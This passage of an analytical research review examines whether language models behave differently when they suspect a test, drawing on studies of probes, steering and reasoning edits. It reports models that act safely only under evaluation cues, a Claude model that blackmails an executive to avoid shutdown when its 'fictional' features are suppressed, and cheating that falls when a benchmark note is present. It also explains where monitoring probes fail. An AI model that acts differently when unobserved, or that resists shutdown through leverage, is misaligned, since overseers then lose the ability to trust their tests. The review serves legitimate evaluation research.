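| **Option list** | 0.21 | 0.39 |

The 0.21 is now the refusal rate for a prompt someone could send: "Which of these opens a pin-tumbler lock along with a pick: a tension wrench, a torch, a hammer or a spoon?" The tester doesn't have to measure the model's belief or find rare runs in which a full exam layout raises no suspicion. The table also shows interactions. If suspicion has a larger effect when the model must answer with a letter, as in the earlier variation on the example, the bottom row becomes 0.23 and 0.47, and the four cells give both ways of splitting the total effect.

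The design works only if each part acts along one route. The option list alone may well raise suspicion. If it makes the model suspect a test half the time, the rate for the list alone becomes 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.30. The tester would attribute 14 points to the task when 9 of them come from suspicion. She could check for this error by measuring suspicion with and without the list, but the design was supposed to make measuring belief unnecessary.

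The trimmings can also change the task. "Select one answer" is an instruction as well as a sign of an exam, and "[2 marks]" suggests how much to write. Both parts might also make the same sentence in the model's reasoning more likely. In either case, the four refusal rates would still be valid measurements, but they would no longer isolate the effect of suspicion.

If the tester counts the letters A to D among the trimmings, the right-hand column also includes the effect of any learned habit of refusing when lettered options appear. She therefore shouldn't report the result as the effect of the model's belief that it is being tested.

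### Why finite tests leave several explanations

Splitting the layout tells the tester about the cues that she thought to vary. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a more general limit on what she can learn from behaviour. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The tester observes the model in only a finite set of interactions.
- The possible models include some that adjust their behaviour to signs of being tested.
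- At least two of the possible models behave identically in every interaction that the tester observes and differently elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no test built from those interactions can determine which of the two models she has. A good result shows only that her model is one of those that would produce it.

The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit rather than a universal impossibility. How much it should worry a tester depends on how plausible the badly behaved members of the set are. The theorem treats every member as possible without considering how likely each one is, and training may make some of them very unlikely.

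A simulation in the same paper shows how badly such a test can mislead. Agents cross a grid with deadly lava tiles and a bridge. The bridge always has guardrails during testing, but only half the time in later use. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while the other acts cautiously only when it sees many guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut. Over 100,000 test episodes, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In later use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.381%. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model to follow different policies depending on whether its instructions signalled an evaluation, to demonstrate that a real model can implement such a switch.

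The simulated tester could have exposed the second agent by removing the guardrails from some test episodes, just as a tester of language models can vary the layout. A model might then respond to some other cue that she has left constant. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far this can go. If Z is everything the model can observe and R is whether it is in a test or in use, with each equally likely, then

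$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}.$$

V is the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any behaviour. The *mutual information* I(Z;R) measures how much Z reveals about R. If the prompts reveal nothing about the setting, the model can't behave differently in tests.

Under this bound, guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points requires mutual information of no more than 0.00125 (in natural units), which is demanding in practice. If layout were the only cue, multiple-choice prompts could make up about 52.5% of tests and 47.5% of ordinary use, but little more imbalance than that would be allowed. The bound also applies to the total gap across all routes, so it can't be used to tell whether a remaining gap comes from the task or from suspicion.

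Santos-Grueiro distinguishes a fragile model, which relies on a familiar cue and fails without it, from a strategic one, which uses the cue to select an objective. The theorem applies to both because they can behave identically throughout a test. Santos-Grueiro recommends adding evidence from inside the model to narrow down the possibilities, but notes that researchers have not yet established which internal features indicate robust good behaviour and which only reflect a response to the test.

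## Can a model's belief that it is being tested be measured separately from the layout?

To use the mediation formula, a tester has to know for each run whether the model suspected a test. She could search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or ask the model afterwards. She could also look for the suspicion in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt.

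Researchers usually read activations with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier. They record the activations for two groups of prompts, such as test items and ordinary chats, and find a weighted sum of the activations that is high for one group and low for the other. They can then compute that sum for a new prompt. But this method picks up anything that separates the two groups. If every test item has lettered options and no chat does, a sum that responds to lettered options will sort the prompts perfectly, even if the model doesn't believe it is being tested.

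### A probe that reads the layout

Viliana Devbunova looked for this problem in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, the study mentioned earlier that varies format and purpose separately. The test items in benchmark format were multiple-choice questions from MMLU and ARC and maths word problems from GSM8K. The free-form test items were opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogue. The ordinary free-form prompts were the opening messages of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and rewritten versions of these messages served as the ordinary prompts in benchmark format.

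The benchmark items were longer than the users' messages, with a median of 248 characters against 113. Devbunova therefore chose messages whose lengths matched, which left 1,076 prompts in each group. She trained the standard probe on these two groups alone and the "paired" probe on all four. Both used activations from one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as tests.

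| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Test items, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test items, free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests, free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe labelled nearly all of the rewritten requests as tests and missed every free-form test item. Format and purpose always went together in its training data, so a rule based on format alone worked as well as any other. Formal language doesn't explain the result, because the probe labelled almost none of the users' requests as tests when the rewriting gave them an academic tone but no benchmark template.

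The paired probe seems much closer to what a tester needs, but it may have learned to recognise which collection a prompt came from instead. All the free-form test items came from MuTual, all the users' requests came from one set of shared conversations, and Devbunova tested the probe on a random fifth of the same material. Turning a request for help with a cover letter into a multiple-choice question doesn't change its topic, so the topic could still show which collection it came from. Length could too, because MuTual's opening lines are shorter than the other prompts and Devbunova matched lengths for only one pair of groups.

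Neither probe labelled any of 920 harmful requests from two safety benchmarks as a test. We would expect this result if the paired probe had learned to recognise particular collections, but it could also occur if a fairly small model represents harmful requests as real use. Training the probe on some benchmarks and testing it on others would help to distinguish these explanations.

Even a probe that passed that check might not measure suspicion. The labels record what a prompt was for, which is close to the actual setting (E), but the tester needs to measure the model's belief (B). The paired probe labels all opening lines of everyday conversations as tests, although such lines give a model little reason to suspect one, so it is probably detecting something else there. Devbunova acknowledges that the study used stand-in datasets, one model and only linear probes. A nonlinear classifier might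 find a signal that no linear probe can isolate.

### Models asked to recognise tests

Models also rely on format when researchers ask them whether a prompt is a test. Nayan and colleagues had 37 open models sort 500 chat transcripts into tests and real use. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. Twenty-four models scored above chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17 to its score, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07.

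On Devbunova's four groups of prompts, the best score among 32 runs was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.508, down from 0.676 on the transcripts, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.491, down from 0.644. Both correctly identified over 90% of the test items in benchmark format but also mistook nearly all of the rewritten user requests for tests.

These scores probably understate the models' ability. If a model classifies a line of small talk from MuTual as ordinary conversation, the scoring counts that sensible judgement as an error.

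Wording also affected the results. On 400 questions about whether the developer was overseeing the model, a neutral paraphrase significantly reduced accuracy in 13 of 36 models. Adding a statement that the model was being tested made 21 of 35 models worse at distinguishing tests from real use.

Nayan and colleagues argue that a model's activations still carry the distinction even when its answers are wrong. They trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations for the original questions, then tested it on reworded versions of questions it hadn't seen. The model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while the probe's AUROC never fell below 0.98. But a simpler probe, based on the difference between the two groups' average activations, stayed near chance on the same questions. Detecting the distinction therefore seems to require a probe fitted to this question set, and such a probe can rely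 on any regular difference in wording between the two groups.

Rewording a question is also a smaller change than giving it a different layout. On Devbunova's prompts, probes for ten Gemma models scored between 0.631 and 0.752 at each model's best layer, and between 0.459 and 0.601 when averaged over all layers. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores makes a probe look better than it would be in use.

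In a smaller experiment on what these probes respond to, Nayan and colleagues broke Gemma 3 1B's activations into many separate features and looked for those most similar to the probe's direction. None was very similar, and the ones they decoded on the "test" side corresponded to digits and capital letters. They treat this as exploratory, and the model is tiny, but we would expect these features from a probe that responds to numbered questions and lettered options.

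### Does the probe's direction affect behaviour?

*Steering* means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, as the model runs. If the direction represents a belief that affects behaviour, steering should change the behaviour. Nayan and colleagues found little effect when they steered at one layer. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards "test" at three layers at once, its AUROC on the transcripts fell from 0.676 to 0.552, whereas a random direction of the same strength gave 0.685. Steering also changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, up when they steered towards "test" and down when towards "real use".

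So the direction has some influence, but it is hard to equate with test belief. Steering away from "test" lowered the AUROC to 0.601, and steering along a random direction lowered it nearly as much, to 0.608. Steering towards "test" made Llama comply with more harmful requests, but a written statement that a grader would assess the response made the 35 models in the framing experiment comply with fewer on average. If both interventions raised the same belief, we might expect them to change compliance in the same way, though the two experiments don't cover the same set of models.

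The effects of framing also depend heavily on the cue and the model. Nayan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused outright on 16.5% of 2,587 tasks when they presented them as real, and on 10.7% when they presented the same tasks as hypothetical. Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers, and compliance rose by only 0.1 points. But Qwen2 7B's compliance with harmful requests rose by 30.1 points when they told it the requests were hypothetical. Across 35 models and four added framings, 21 of 140 changes were statistically significant. Repeating identical harmless prompts produced an average difference of 0.14 points, so noise in the procedure can't explain the large effects.

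If these experiments all measured one trait, models that scored high on one measure would tend to score high on the others. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures in pairs and found only 1 significant correlation out of 15. Skill at sorting transcripts did not correlate significantly with skill at sorting Devbunova's prompts (−0.18) or with how well a probe worked (−0.11). A tester therefore can't substitute one measure for another, although they could still reflect one trait, because noisy measures correlate weakly even when they have a common cause.

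The exception was a correlation of −0.79 between skill at sorting transcripts and sensitivity to framing. Models that were better at spotting tests tended to change their compliance less when the framing changed, and model size doesn't explain this. A high detection score is therefore poor evidence that a model's refusals depend on its suspicion that it is being tested.

### Stated suspicion

Reading a model's reasoning avoids the problems of probes, but it may reveal very little evidence that the model thinks it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, and collected three responses to each. A language model then rated each response from 0, for no sign that the responding model thought it was being tested, to 3, for changing its answer because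 of the test. At least 93.9% of every model's responses scored 0. Most of the rest scored 1, for faint or ambiguous hints, and no model clearly recognised a test in more than 0.2% of its responses.

These rates depend on the instructions to the rating model. Heidari and colleagues also tried looser instructions, which asked for a score from 0 to 100 without defining the values in between. For the fine-tuned Olmo models, the share of responses with some sign of awareness rose from 3–6% to 57–67%. The researchers read 80 responses, from four models, that scored high on the looser scale and 0 on the strict one. Only four of the 80 explicitly mentioned evaluation. In most of the others, the model discussed the role the prompt had assigned it, such as a shop manager who must hide the reason for a closure. The low figures are therefore more credible, at least as a measure of what the models wrote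 down.

The same models do seem to register some difference between tests and real use. Heidari and colleagues built a probe from 16 pairs of short prompts. In each pair, one prompt says that the model is talking to a real user and the other says that it is talking to an AI evaluator. At its best layer, the probe distinguished MASK prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. Heidari and colleagues think surface features are unlikely to dominate the probe because the paired prompts match in style and topic. But MASK prompts and real conversations differ in topic, style and length, and a probe built from matched pairs can still respond to those differences. The study also didn't vary format separately from purpose.

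Even the sign of a probe's score can be unreliable. In one of the six models, Nemotron, averaging the score over the whole prompt separated the two groups in the middle and late layers, but in the reverse of the expected order. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes a similar difficulty. Its probe direction comes from activations at the answer, but its scores are averages over the words of the prompt, so a higher score doesn't simply mean "more like a test".

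The mediation formula depends on whether the two measures agree on individual prompts, and they barely do. Across all six models and every layer, the correlation between the probe's score and the rating of stated suspicion stayed below 0.19. In four of the models, it was no higher than could come from a random direction. A strong correlation would be hard to find with so few statements of suspicion, but Heidari and colleagues argue that a probe measuring what drives those statements should still have produced a clearer one.

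Steering along the probe's direction made models talk about evaluation more. The largest increase was about 1.5 points on the four-level scale, in Qwen3-8B, compared with about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. But the paired prompts contain phrases like "AI evaluator", so steering might make a model write about evaluation without reproducing what happens when the model starts to suspect a test on its own.

A model's silence about being tested is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked after an interaction, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* to show why a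 falling rate of stated suspicion is ambiguous. Asking the model afterwards doesn't settle whether it already suspected a test, because the question itself suggests one.

### A model trained to signal its suspicion

To check a measure of belief, researchers need to know what the model believed in each run. Donnelly and colleagues tried to make this possible by training a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believes a prompt is a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning.

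The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU's multiple-choice questions, 14.8% of answers in a collection of real conversations, and 5.0% of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench. On the safety benchmark SG-Bench, it appeared in 1.5% of answers to the original prompts and 18.9% of answers to the multiple-choice version. The SG-Bench comparison resembles our lock example, although the two versions may differ in more than layout.

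When Donnelly and colleagues told the model that the interaction was not an evaluation, the rate on MMLU dropped from 99.7% to 0.1%, even though the lettered options were still there. So in this model, the sign can change while the layout stays the same. That is encouraging for testers who need multiple-choice runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test. But telling the model that it was in deployment left the rate at 98.3%. Donnelly and colleagues point out that developers can also evaluate a deployed model, so this statement doesn't rule out a test. The sign may also depend partly on the word "evaluation", which appeared in the rule the model learned.

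They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared, using ten linear probes and two newer techniques. The Jacobian Lens translates activations into words, and Activation Oracles are copies of a model trained to answer questions about activations. Across four datasets, the best median AUROCs were 0.66 for the probes, 0.72 for the lens and 0.63 for the oracles. A probe built using Heidari and colleagues' method had a median of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing.

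That probe did reach 0.931 on one dataset, BIG-Bench Hard, but each prompt there began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Without checking the first word, a researcher could have mistaken a measure of the prompt's wording for a measure of the model's belief.

The sign is also an imperfect standard. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model wrote that it was looking at a test question (correlation 0.42), but not on those where the model wrote that somebody intended to test it (−0.09). The second kind of suspicion probably matters more for refusals. All these results come from one trained model, and Donnelly and colleagues built the detection methods on the original model before applying them to the trained one. That keeps the methods from simply learning what the sign means, but may also lower their scores.

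### How measurement error changes the worked example

In the worked example, the model refuses 39% of multiple-choice prompts and 16% of free-form ones. Of the 23-point difference, the belief accounts for 18 points and the task for 5. A probe that reads only the layout can't recover this split, because it flags every multiple-choice run as suspicious and no free-form run. The formula uses the refusal rate in unflagged multiple-choice runs, but there aren't any, so the overlap condition fails.

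A few random misses by the probe would make the problem worse. If it failed to flag 5.5% of multiple-choice runs for reasons unrelated to suspicion, the tester would have the unflagged runs she needed. But flagged and unflagged runs would both have a refusal rate of 39%, so the formula would attribute all 23 points to the task and none to the belief.

A developer who used the same probe in training, and penalised the model whenever its refusals depended on the probe's reading, would make the opposite mistake. That penalty would amount to the blanket rule about layout, which removes the permitted 5 points along with the forbidden 18.

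Now suppose the probe does measure suspicion, but makes mistakes. It flags 80% of the runs in which the model suspects a test (its *sensitivity*) and correctly leaves 80% of the others unflagged (its *specificity*). Its errors don't depend on the layout or on whether the model refuses. Writing B̂ for the probe's reading, the flagged shares are

$$P(\hat{B}=1 \mid F=1) = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$
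$$P(\hat{B}=1 \mid F=0) = 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

In the flagged multiple-choice runs, the model really suspects a test 94% of the time (0.64/0.68). In the unflagged ones, it still does so half the time (0.16/0.32). The refusal rates in the two groups are therefore

$$\text{flagged: } 0.15 + 0.30 \times 0.94 = 0.432$$
$$\text{unflagged: } 0.15 + 0.30 \times 0.50 = 0.300$$

The mediation formula weights these rates by how often the probe flags free-form runs:

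$$0.432 \times 0.32 + 0.300 \times 0.68 = 0.342$$

The correct figure is 0.21. Using 0.342 instead, the tester would attribute about 0.05 (0.39 − 0.342) to the belief and about 0.18 (0.342 − 0.16) to the task. This nearly reverses the two shares, so she would treat most of the effect that the criterion forbids as allowed.

The error is this large because the mistakes enter the calculation twice. They shrink the apparent effect of suspicion on refusals from 30 points to about 13, and the apparent effect of layout on suspicion from 60 points to 36. The product of the two is then about 0.05 (0.13 × 0.36) instead of 0.18 (0.30 × 0.60). *Analytic Results on the Bias Due to Nondifferential Misclassification* (Ogburn and VanderWeele, 2012) analyses the general case, in which a two-valued cause acts partly through a two-valued mediator and the errors in measuring the mediator don't depend on the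 cause. Such errors typically make the effect through the mediator look too small and the direct effect look too large.

An accuracy of 80% is also optimistic. If a probe's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, 80% sensitivity and specificity correspond to an AUROC of about 0.88. Donnelly and colleagues' best median AUROC, 0.72, corresponds to sensitivity and specificity of about 66%. The table shows how the formula would split the 23 points with this and other measures.

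| Measure of suspicion | Attributed to the belief | Attributed to the task |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 80% sensitivity and specificity | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 66% sensitivity and specificity | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Model states 5% of its suspicions and never states a false one | 0.002 | 0.228 |
| No errors in multiple-choice runs, never flags free-form runs | 0.24 | −0.01 |

In the fourth row, the tester searches the model's reasoning for stated suspicion. Every statement she finds is true, but she misses so many suspicious runs that the belief seems to contribute almost nothing. In the last row, the errors do depend on layout. The probe works perfectly on multiple-choice prompts but misses the suspicion in free-form runs. It therefore exaggerates how much suspicion the layout adds, and the formula attributes too much to the belief. A tester who doesn't know how her probe's errors vary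 with layout can't tell whether her estimate is too high or too low.

If she does know the error rates, she can correct for them. With 80% sensitivity and specificity, the flagged share is 0.2 + 0.6p, where p is the true share of suspicious runs. A flagged share of 0.68 therefore means that p is 0.8. She can treat refusals in the same way. Flagged refusals make up 29.4% of all multiple-choice runs, and refusals of both kinds make up 39%. If a is the share of runs in which the model both suspects a test and refuses, then

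$$0.8a + 0.2(0.39 - a) = 0.294, \quad \text{so} \quad a = 0.36.$$

The refusal rate with suspicion is then 0.36/0.8 = 0.45, and the rate without it is 0.03/0.2 = 0.15. These are the true values, and using them in the formula recovers the 18 and 5 points. This correction magnifies chance variation more when the probe is less accurate, so a weak probe requires many more runs.

To learn the error rates, though, the tester needs runs in each layout where she already knows what the model believed. Donnelly and colleagues' section sign shows approximately what one specially trained model believed. For an ordinary model, she could put the lock question in prompts designed to make suspicion nearly certain or nearly absent, and check how often the probe's readings matched the intended level of suspicion. But a probe that reliably detects suspicion when the prompt announces a test may still miss suspicion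 caused by four lettered options.

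## What happens when the belief is changed and the task is held fixed?

The mediation formula estimates what a model would do if its belief were different, using runs in which it happened to have that different belief. In an ideal experiment, the tester would change the belief herself. She would keep the multiple-choice version of the lock question, give the model the suspicion it would have had under free text, and count refusals. The model in the worked example should refuse 21% of the time.

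Nobody could do this to an admissions committee, but researchers can rerun a neural network's computation with some of its activations replaced. The tester would take three steps:

1. Run the model on the free-text prompt and save the activations that hold its belief about being tested.
2. Run it on the multiple-choice prompt and, where the network would compute those activations, substitute the saved ones.
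3. Let the network compute everything that follows as usual, and record whether it refuses.

This produces the nested counterfactual Y(1, B(0)). In 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described a finer version called *path patching*, which sends the substituted activations only to chosen later parts of the network and the originals to the rest. The criterion mostly doesn't need this refinement, because it forbids every path through B. But path patching could help with the exemption for what a model says about its own beliefs. The tester could send the free-text belief to the parts that determine whether the model refuses, and leave the original belief in the parts that produce its answer to "Is this a test?"

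Substitution avoids the overlap problem because the tester no longer has to find multiple-choice runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test. If the belief forms while the network reads the prompt, it is the same in every run, since reading involves no randomness. If it forms later, as the model writes out its reasoning, the tester can take beliefs from randomly chosen free-text runs. In the worked example, this random pairing still gives an average refusal rate of 21%, because the effects of task and belief are additive.

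It is hard to find activations that encode only the belief. The four lettered options also remain in the model's input, so the belief that it is being tested may return a few words later unless the tester repeats the substitution at every step.

### What existing experiments estimate

Researchers have so far used cruder interventions, which answer different questions.

| What the researcher does | What the result estimates |
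|---|---|
| Adds or removes a statement of suspicion in the model's reasoning | The effect of stated suspicion, for a fixed prompt |
| Compares runs that do and don't state suspicion | An association, which other differences between the runs may explain |
| Adds or subtracts a direction in the activations | The effect of everything that direction represents |
| Adds a note about testing to the prompt | The total effect of the note, including any change in the task |

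At best, these interventions turn suspicion on or off, rather than setting it to the level that another layout would have produced. In the worked example, turning it on or off would change the refusal rate by 30 points, but the layout's forbidden effect is only 18 points because the layout doesn't change suspicion in every run. A model could react strongly to steering and still meet the criterion if lettered options don't raise its suspicion.

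### Editing the model's reasoning

The broadest experiment on stated suspicion is the one by Knecht and colleagues, whose conclusion came up at the start. They used eight open reasoning models and four benchmarks of 500 items each, covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinion, and they did three things:

- They inserted a sentence about being evaluated into reasoning that had none, either at the very start or about a third of the way through, and let the model continue. For comparison, they inserted sentences in which the model reflected on its thinking without mentioning evaluation.
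- They cut off reasoning just before the first statement of suspicion and had the model continue until it finished without one. In the comparison runs, they cut after the statement instead.
- They ran each prompt ten times without editing anything, and compared the runs that mentioned evaluation with those that didn't.

They measured the change in the distribution of answers with Cohen's ω, where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 medium. On every benchmark, ω was at most 0.06 for insertion a third of the way through and at most 0.12 for removal. In the unedited runs, the share of any type of answer differed by at most 3.7 percentage points.

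Insertion at the very start had a larger effect. On the political items, it moved 11.3% of answers towards taking no position, whereas the later insertion barely moved them. Knecht and colleagues suggest that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. If so, a statement of suspicion in the middle of the reasoning is a poor place to intervene, because the belief may already have affected the answer.

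The averages also hide large differences between models. Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the change on safety. On political items, GPT-OSS-120B shifted 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers, while the other models that shifted became more noncommittal, so the changes partly cancelled out.

A parallel study by Aranguri and Bloom, from the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, reached a different conclusion. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, models voiced suspicion in about 3–6% of responses, and in those responses they refused harmful requests 3 to 18 points more often. The content of the prompts could explain both the suspicion and the refusals. The study did find causal evidence that stated suspicion raised refusals, but only in one model, Kimi K2.5, on one safety benchmark, Fortress.

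Kimi K2.5 was also among Knecht and colleagues' eight models, and its answers on their safety benchmark hardly changed. So the choice of model can't explain the disagreement, but the difference in what each study measured might. Knecht and colleagues scored how harmful each answer was, from 0 to 4, while the parallel study counted refusals. If suspicion turns a cautious, harmless answer into a refusal, the refusal rate rises but the harm score stays at 0. Knecht and colleagues acknowledge that their models rarely gave harmful answers, which left little room for suspicion to make them safer.

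The two results are closer than they look when we consider how much stated suspicion could distort a whole benchmark. If stated suspicion appears in 6% of responses and makes those responses 18 percentage points more likely to be refusals, the overall refusal rate rises by about 1 point (0.06 × 18). If it appeared in half of a model's responses and had the same effect, the rate would rise by 9 points.

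Editing the reasoning has had clearer effects on covert misbehaviour. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from a study of anti-scheming training, in which removing remarks about evaluation from a model's reasoning increased its covert actions. Whether somebody is watching is obviously relevant when a model is deciding whether to hide something, but may be irrelevant when it is giving its view on taxes.

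Removing mentions of evaluation from a model's reasoning may also leave the belief in place. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in test-like contexts. They then resampled the reasoning until no detectable mention of evaluation remained. One model still used type hints 7.0 points more often in test-like contexts, and a smaller one 65.3 points more often. Because the models were deliberately trained to do this, the figures show that an unstated belief can affect behavior, but not how much it usually does. Knecht and colleagues saw a hint of the same thing in ordinary models, which kept returning to evaluation after a mention was cut and often used up all 20 permitted attempts.

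### Steering the belief

Steering could change a belief that the model never states. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct separate test prompts from real ones and classify current safety evaluations as tests. As the previous section explained, such a probe might be detecting the prompts' layout, so we need to know how the model's behaviour changes when researchers steer along the probe's direction.

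Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, wrote pairs of harmful requests, one with realistic details and the other with obviously fake ones, such as a forged transcript for Stanford and one for "Test University". They collected passages of reasoning in which a model did or didn't seem to notice that a scenario was artificial, trained probes on the activations, and steered the model with the resulting directions. Steering could move the share of reasoning that showed such awareness from almost nothing to between 50% and 70%.

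The effect on behaviour depended on the model. Steering the reasoning model QwQ towards awareness raised its compliance with the realistic harmful tasks from 36.2% to 56.3%, whereas steering Qwen3 away from awareness raised its compliance from 20.1% to 41.8%. So awareness of being tested seems to make QwQ more likely to comply and Qwen3 less likely.

Because the prompt stays fixed, these figures come closer to measuring the effect of a belief than a comparison of two prompts would. Without steering, QwQ complied with 69.7% of the fake-looking tasks and 36.2% of the realistic ones. But a transcript from a university that doesn't exist would deceive few employers, so even a model that was certain it was in real use might reasonably treat the two requests differently.

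It is less clear which belief the steering changed. Some of the reasoning that counted as aware was that a document was safe to create because the scenario was an exercise. That is a belief about consequences, and a model can hold it without thinking that it is itself being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also distinguishes suspecting a test of capabilities from suspecting a test of safety. Refusals were more common in responses with either kind of suspicion than in responses with none, though this is only a correlation. An intervention that lowers the overall rate of suspicion might reduce one kind and leave the other almost unchanged.

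In *measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval*, Hua and colleagues came closer to the ideal experiment by creating a model whose response to a test they already knew. They trained it on synthetic documents to believe that it should use type hints when it was being evaluated. Steering it away from the "test" direction then made it behave more as it does in real use, even when the prompt still contained a cue that it was being tested. That is the substitution we want for the lock question, with type hints in place of refusals. However, the direction could have carried the habit of using type hints as well as the belief that it was being tested.

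*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tries to split the steering direction in another specially trained model into one part for recognising the situation and another for choosing the action. Steering along the first part made the model behave more as it did in tests, without a matching increase in statements about tests. This is some evidence that a belief can affect behaviour without the model stating it, at least in a model trained to link the two.

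### Steering in Anthropic's own models

Anthropic has applied similar methods to its commercial models. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card describes features that became more prominent during alignment training, many of them related to fake, fictional or machine-generated content. When Anthropic suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more.

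Anthropic reported an example of this in July 2026. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that the executive who plans to shut it down is hiding an affair. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку* reports that the model never blackmailed him in the ordinary runs, but that representations of "fake" and "fictional" were active before it began to answer. With those representations switched off, it sometimes threatened to expose him.

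The prompt was the same in both conditions, so something the model represented about its situation made it less likely to blackmail. It is harder to say whether that was the belief that it was being tested. A feature for suspicious content could also make a model wary of scam emails. And a person who thinks a story is fictional may behave differently because nobody in it can get hurt, whether or not anyone is grading her.

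According to a later Anthropic system card, quoted in Ivanov's discussion thread *igor ivanov s shortform*, suppressing one direction that contrasted testing with conversation moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced statements about being tested. Suppressing random directions as a control had much smaller effects, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the result. But suppressing Anthropic's other directions for test awareness also had much smaller effects. If all of these directions represented the same belief, suppressing any of them should have produced a similar change. Choosing the direction with the largest effect on misbehaviour may mean choosing the one that overlaps most with misbehaviour itself.

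Anthropic's newer system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports how often awareness appears to matter, but doesn't estimate how much. As cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with tools for reading activations reviews transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scores each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the activations connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives almost no information about the direction or size of any change in behaviour. The judge also infers the connection from the transcript, and nobody removes the awareness to see whether the choice changes.

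The document that sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude is stricter than the criterion. In the passage cheema quotes, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, which means that test belief may never affect behaviour. Claude may still point out that it suspects a test, so the document contains the same exemption for statements about the model's own beliefs.

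### Telling the model that it is in a test

The simplest way to change the belief is to add a sentence to the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a programming task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

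These figures measure the total effect of the line. Besides raising suspicion, the words "measures agent behaviour" may lead the model to infer that its conduct is part of the task, much as a student told to "show your working" infers that the examiner cares about more than the answer. The line also doesn't change a belief the model already holds with certainty, so a small effect could mean either that the belief doesn't matter or that the model was already sure.

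A better comparison would use two notes that are equally strange. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues use this design in *Value Leakage* (2026) to study whether a model's values bias its estimates. For example, they ask how many spots there are on all living giraffes and add a note that the user will donate to a good cause if the answer is above a threshold. In the matching prompt, the good cause gets the money if the answer is below that threshold. Both prompts contain a bet, so its presence can't explain a difference between the answers.

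For the lock question, one note might say that a researcher is checking how the model responds to requests, and the other that a researcher is checking how quickly the web page loads. Both mention a researcher and a check, but only the first is about the model's behaviour. Comparing the model's answers under the two notes would remove the effect of an odd opening sentence, though the first note could still change what the model thinks the task is.

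Betley and colleagues' results are also a warning about relying on written reasoning. Claude models often wrote that they would ignore the bet and give an honest estimate, then revised the number step by step until it fell on the side that helped the good cause. A model could likewise write that it will treat a prompt as real and still let its suspicion affect the answer, in which case editing that sentence wouldn't remove the influence.

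### Models can notice the edits

An inserted sentence is supposed to change only what the model believes about the prompt, but the model may recognise that it didn't write the sentence. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise such insertions. They chose harmless questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as for indie games over blockbusters, and started its reasoning or answer with an argument for the other side.

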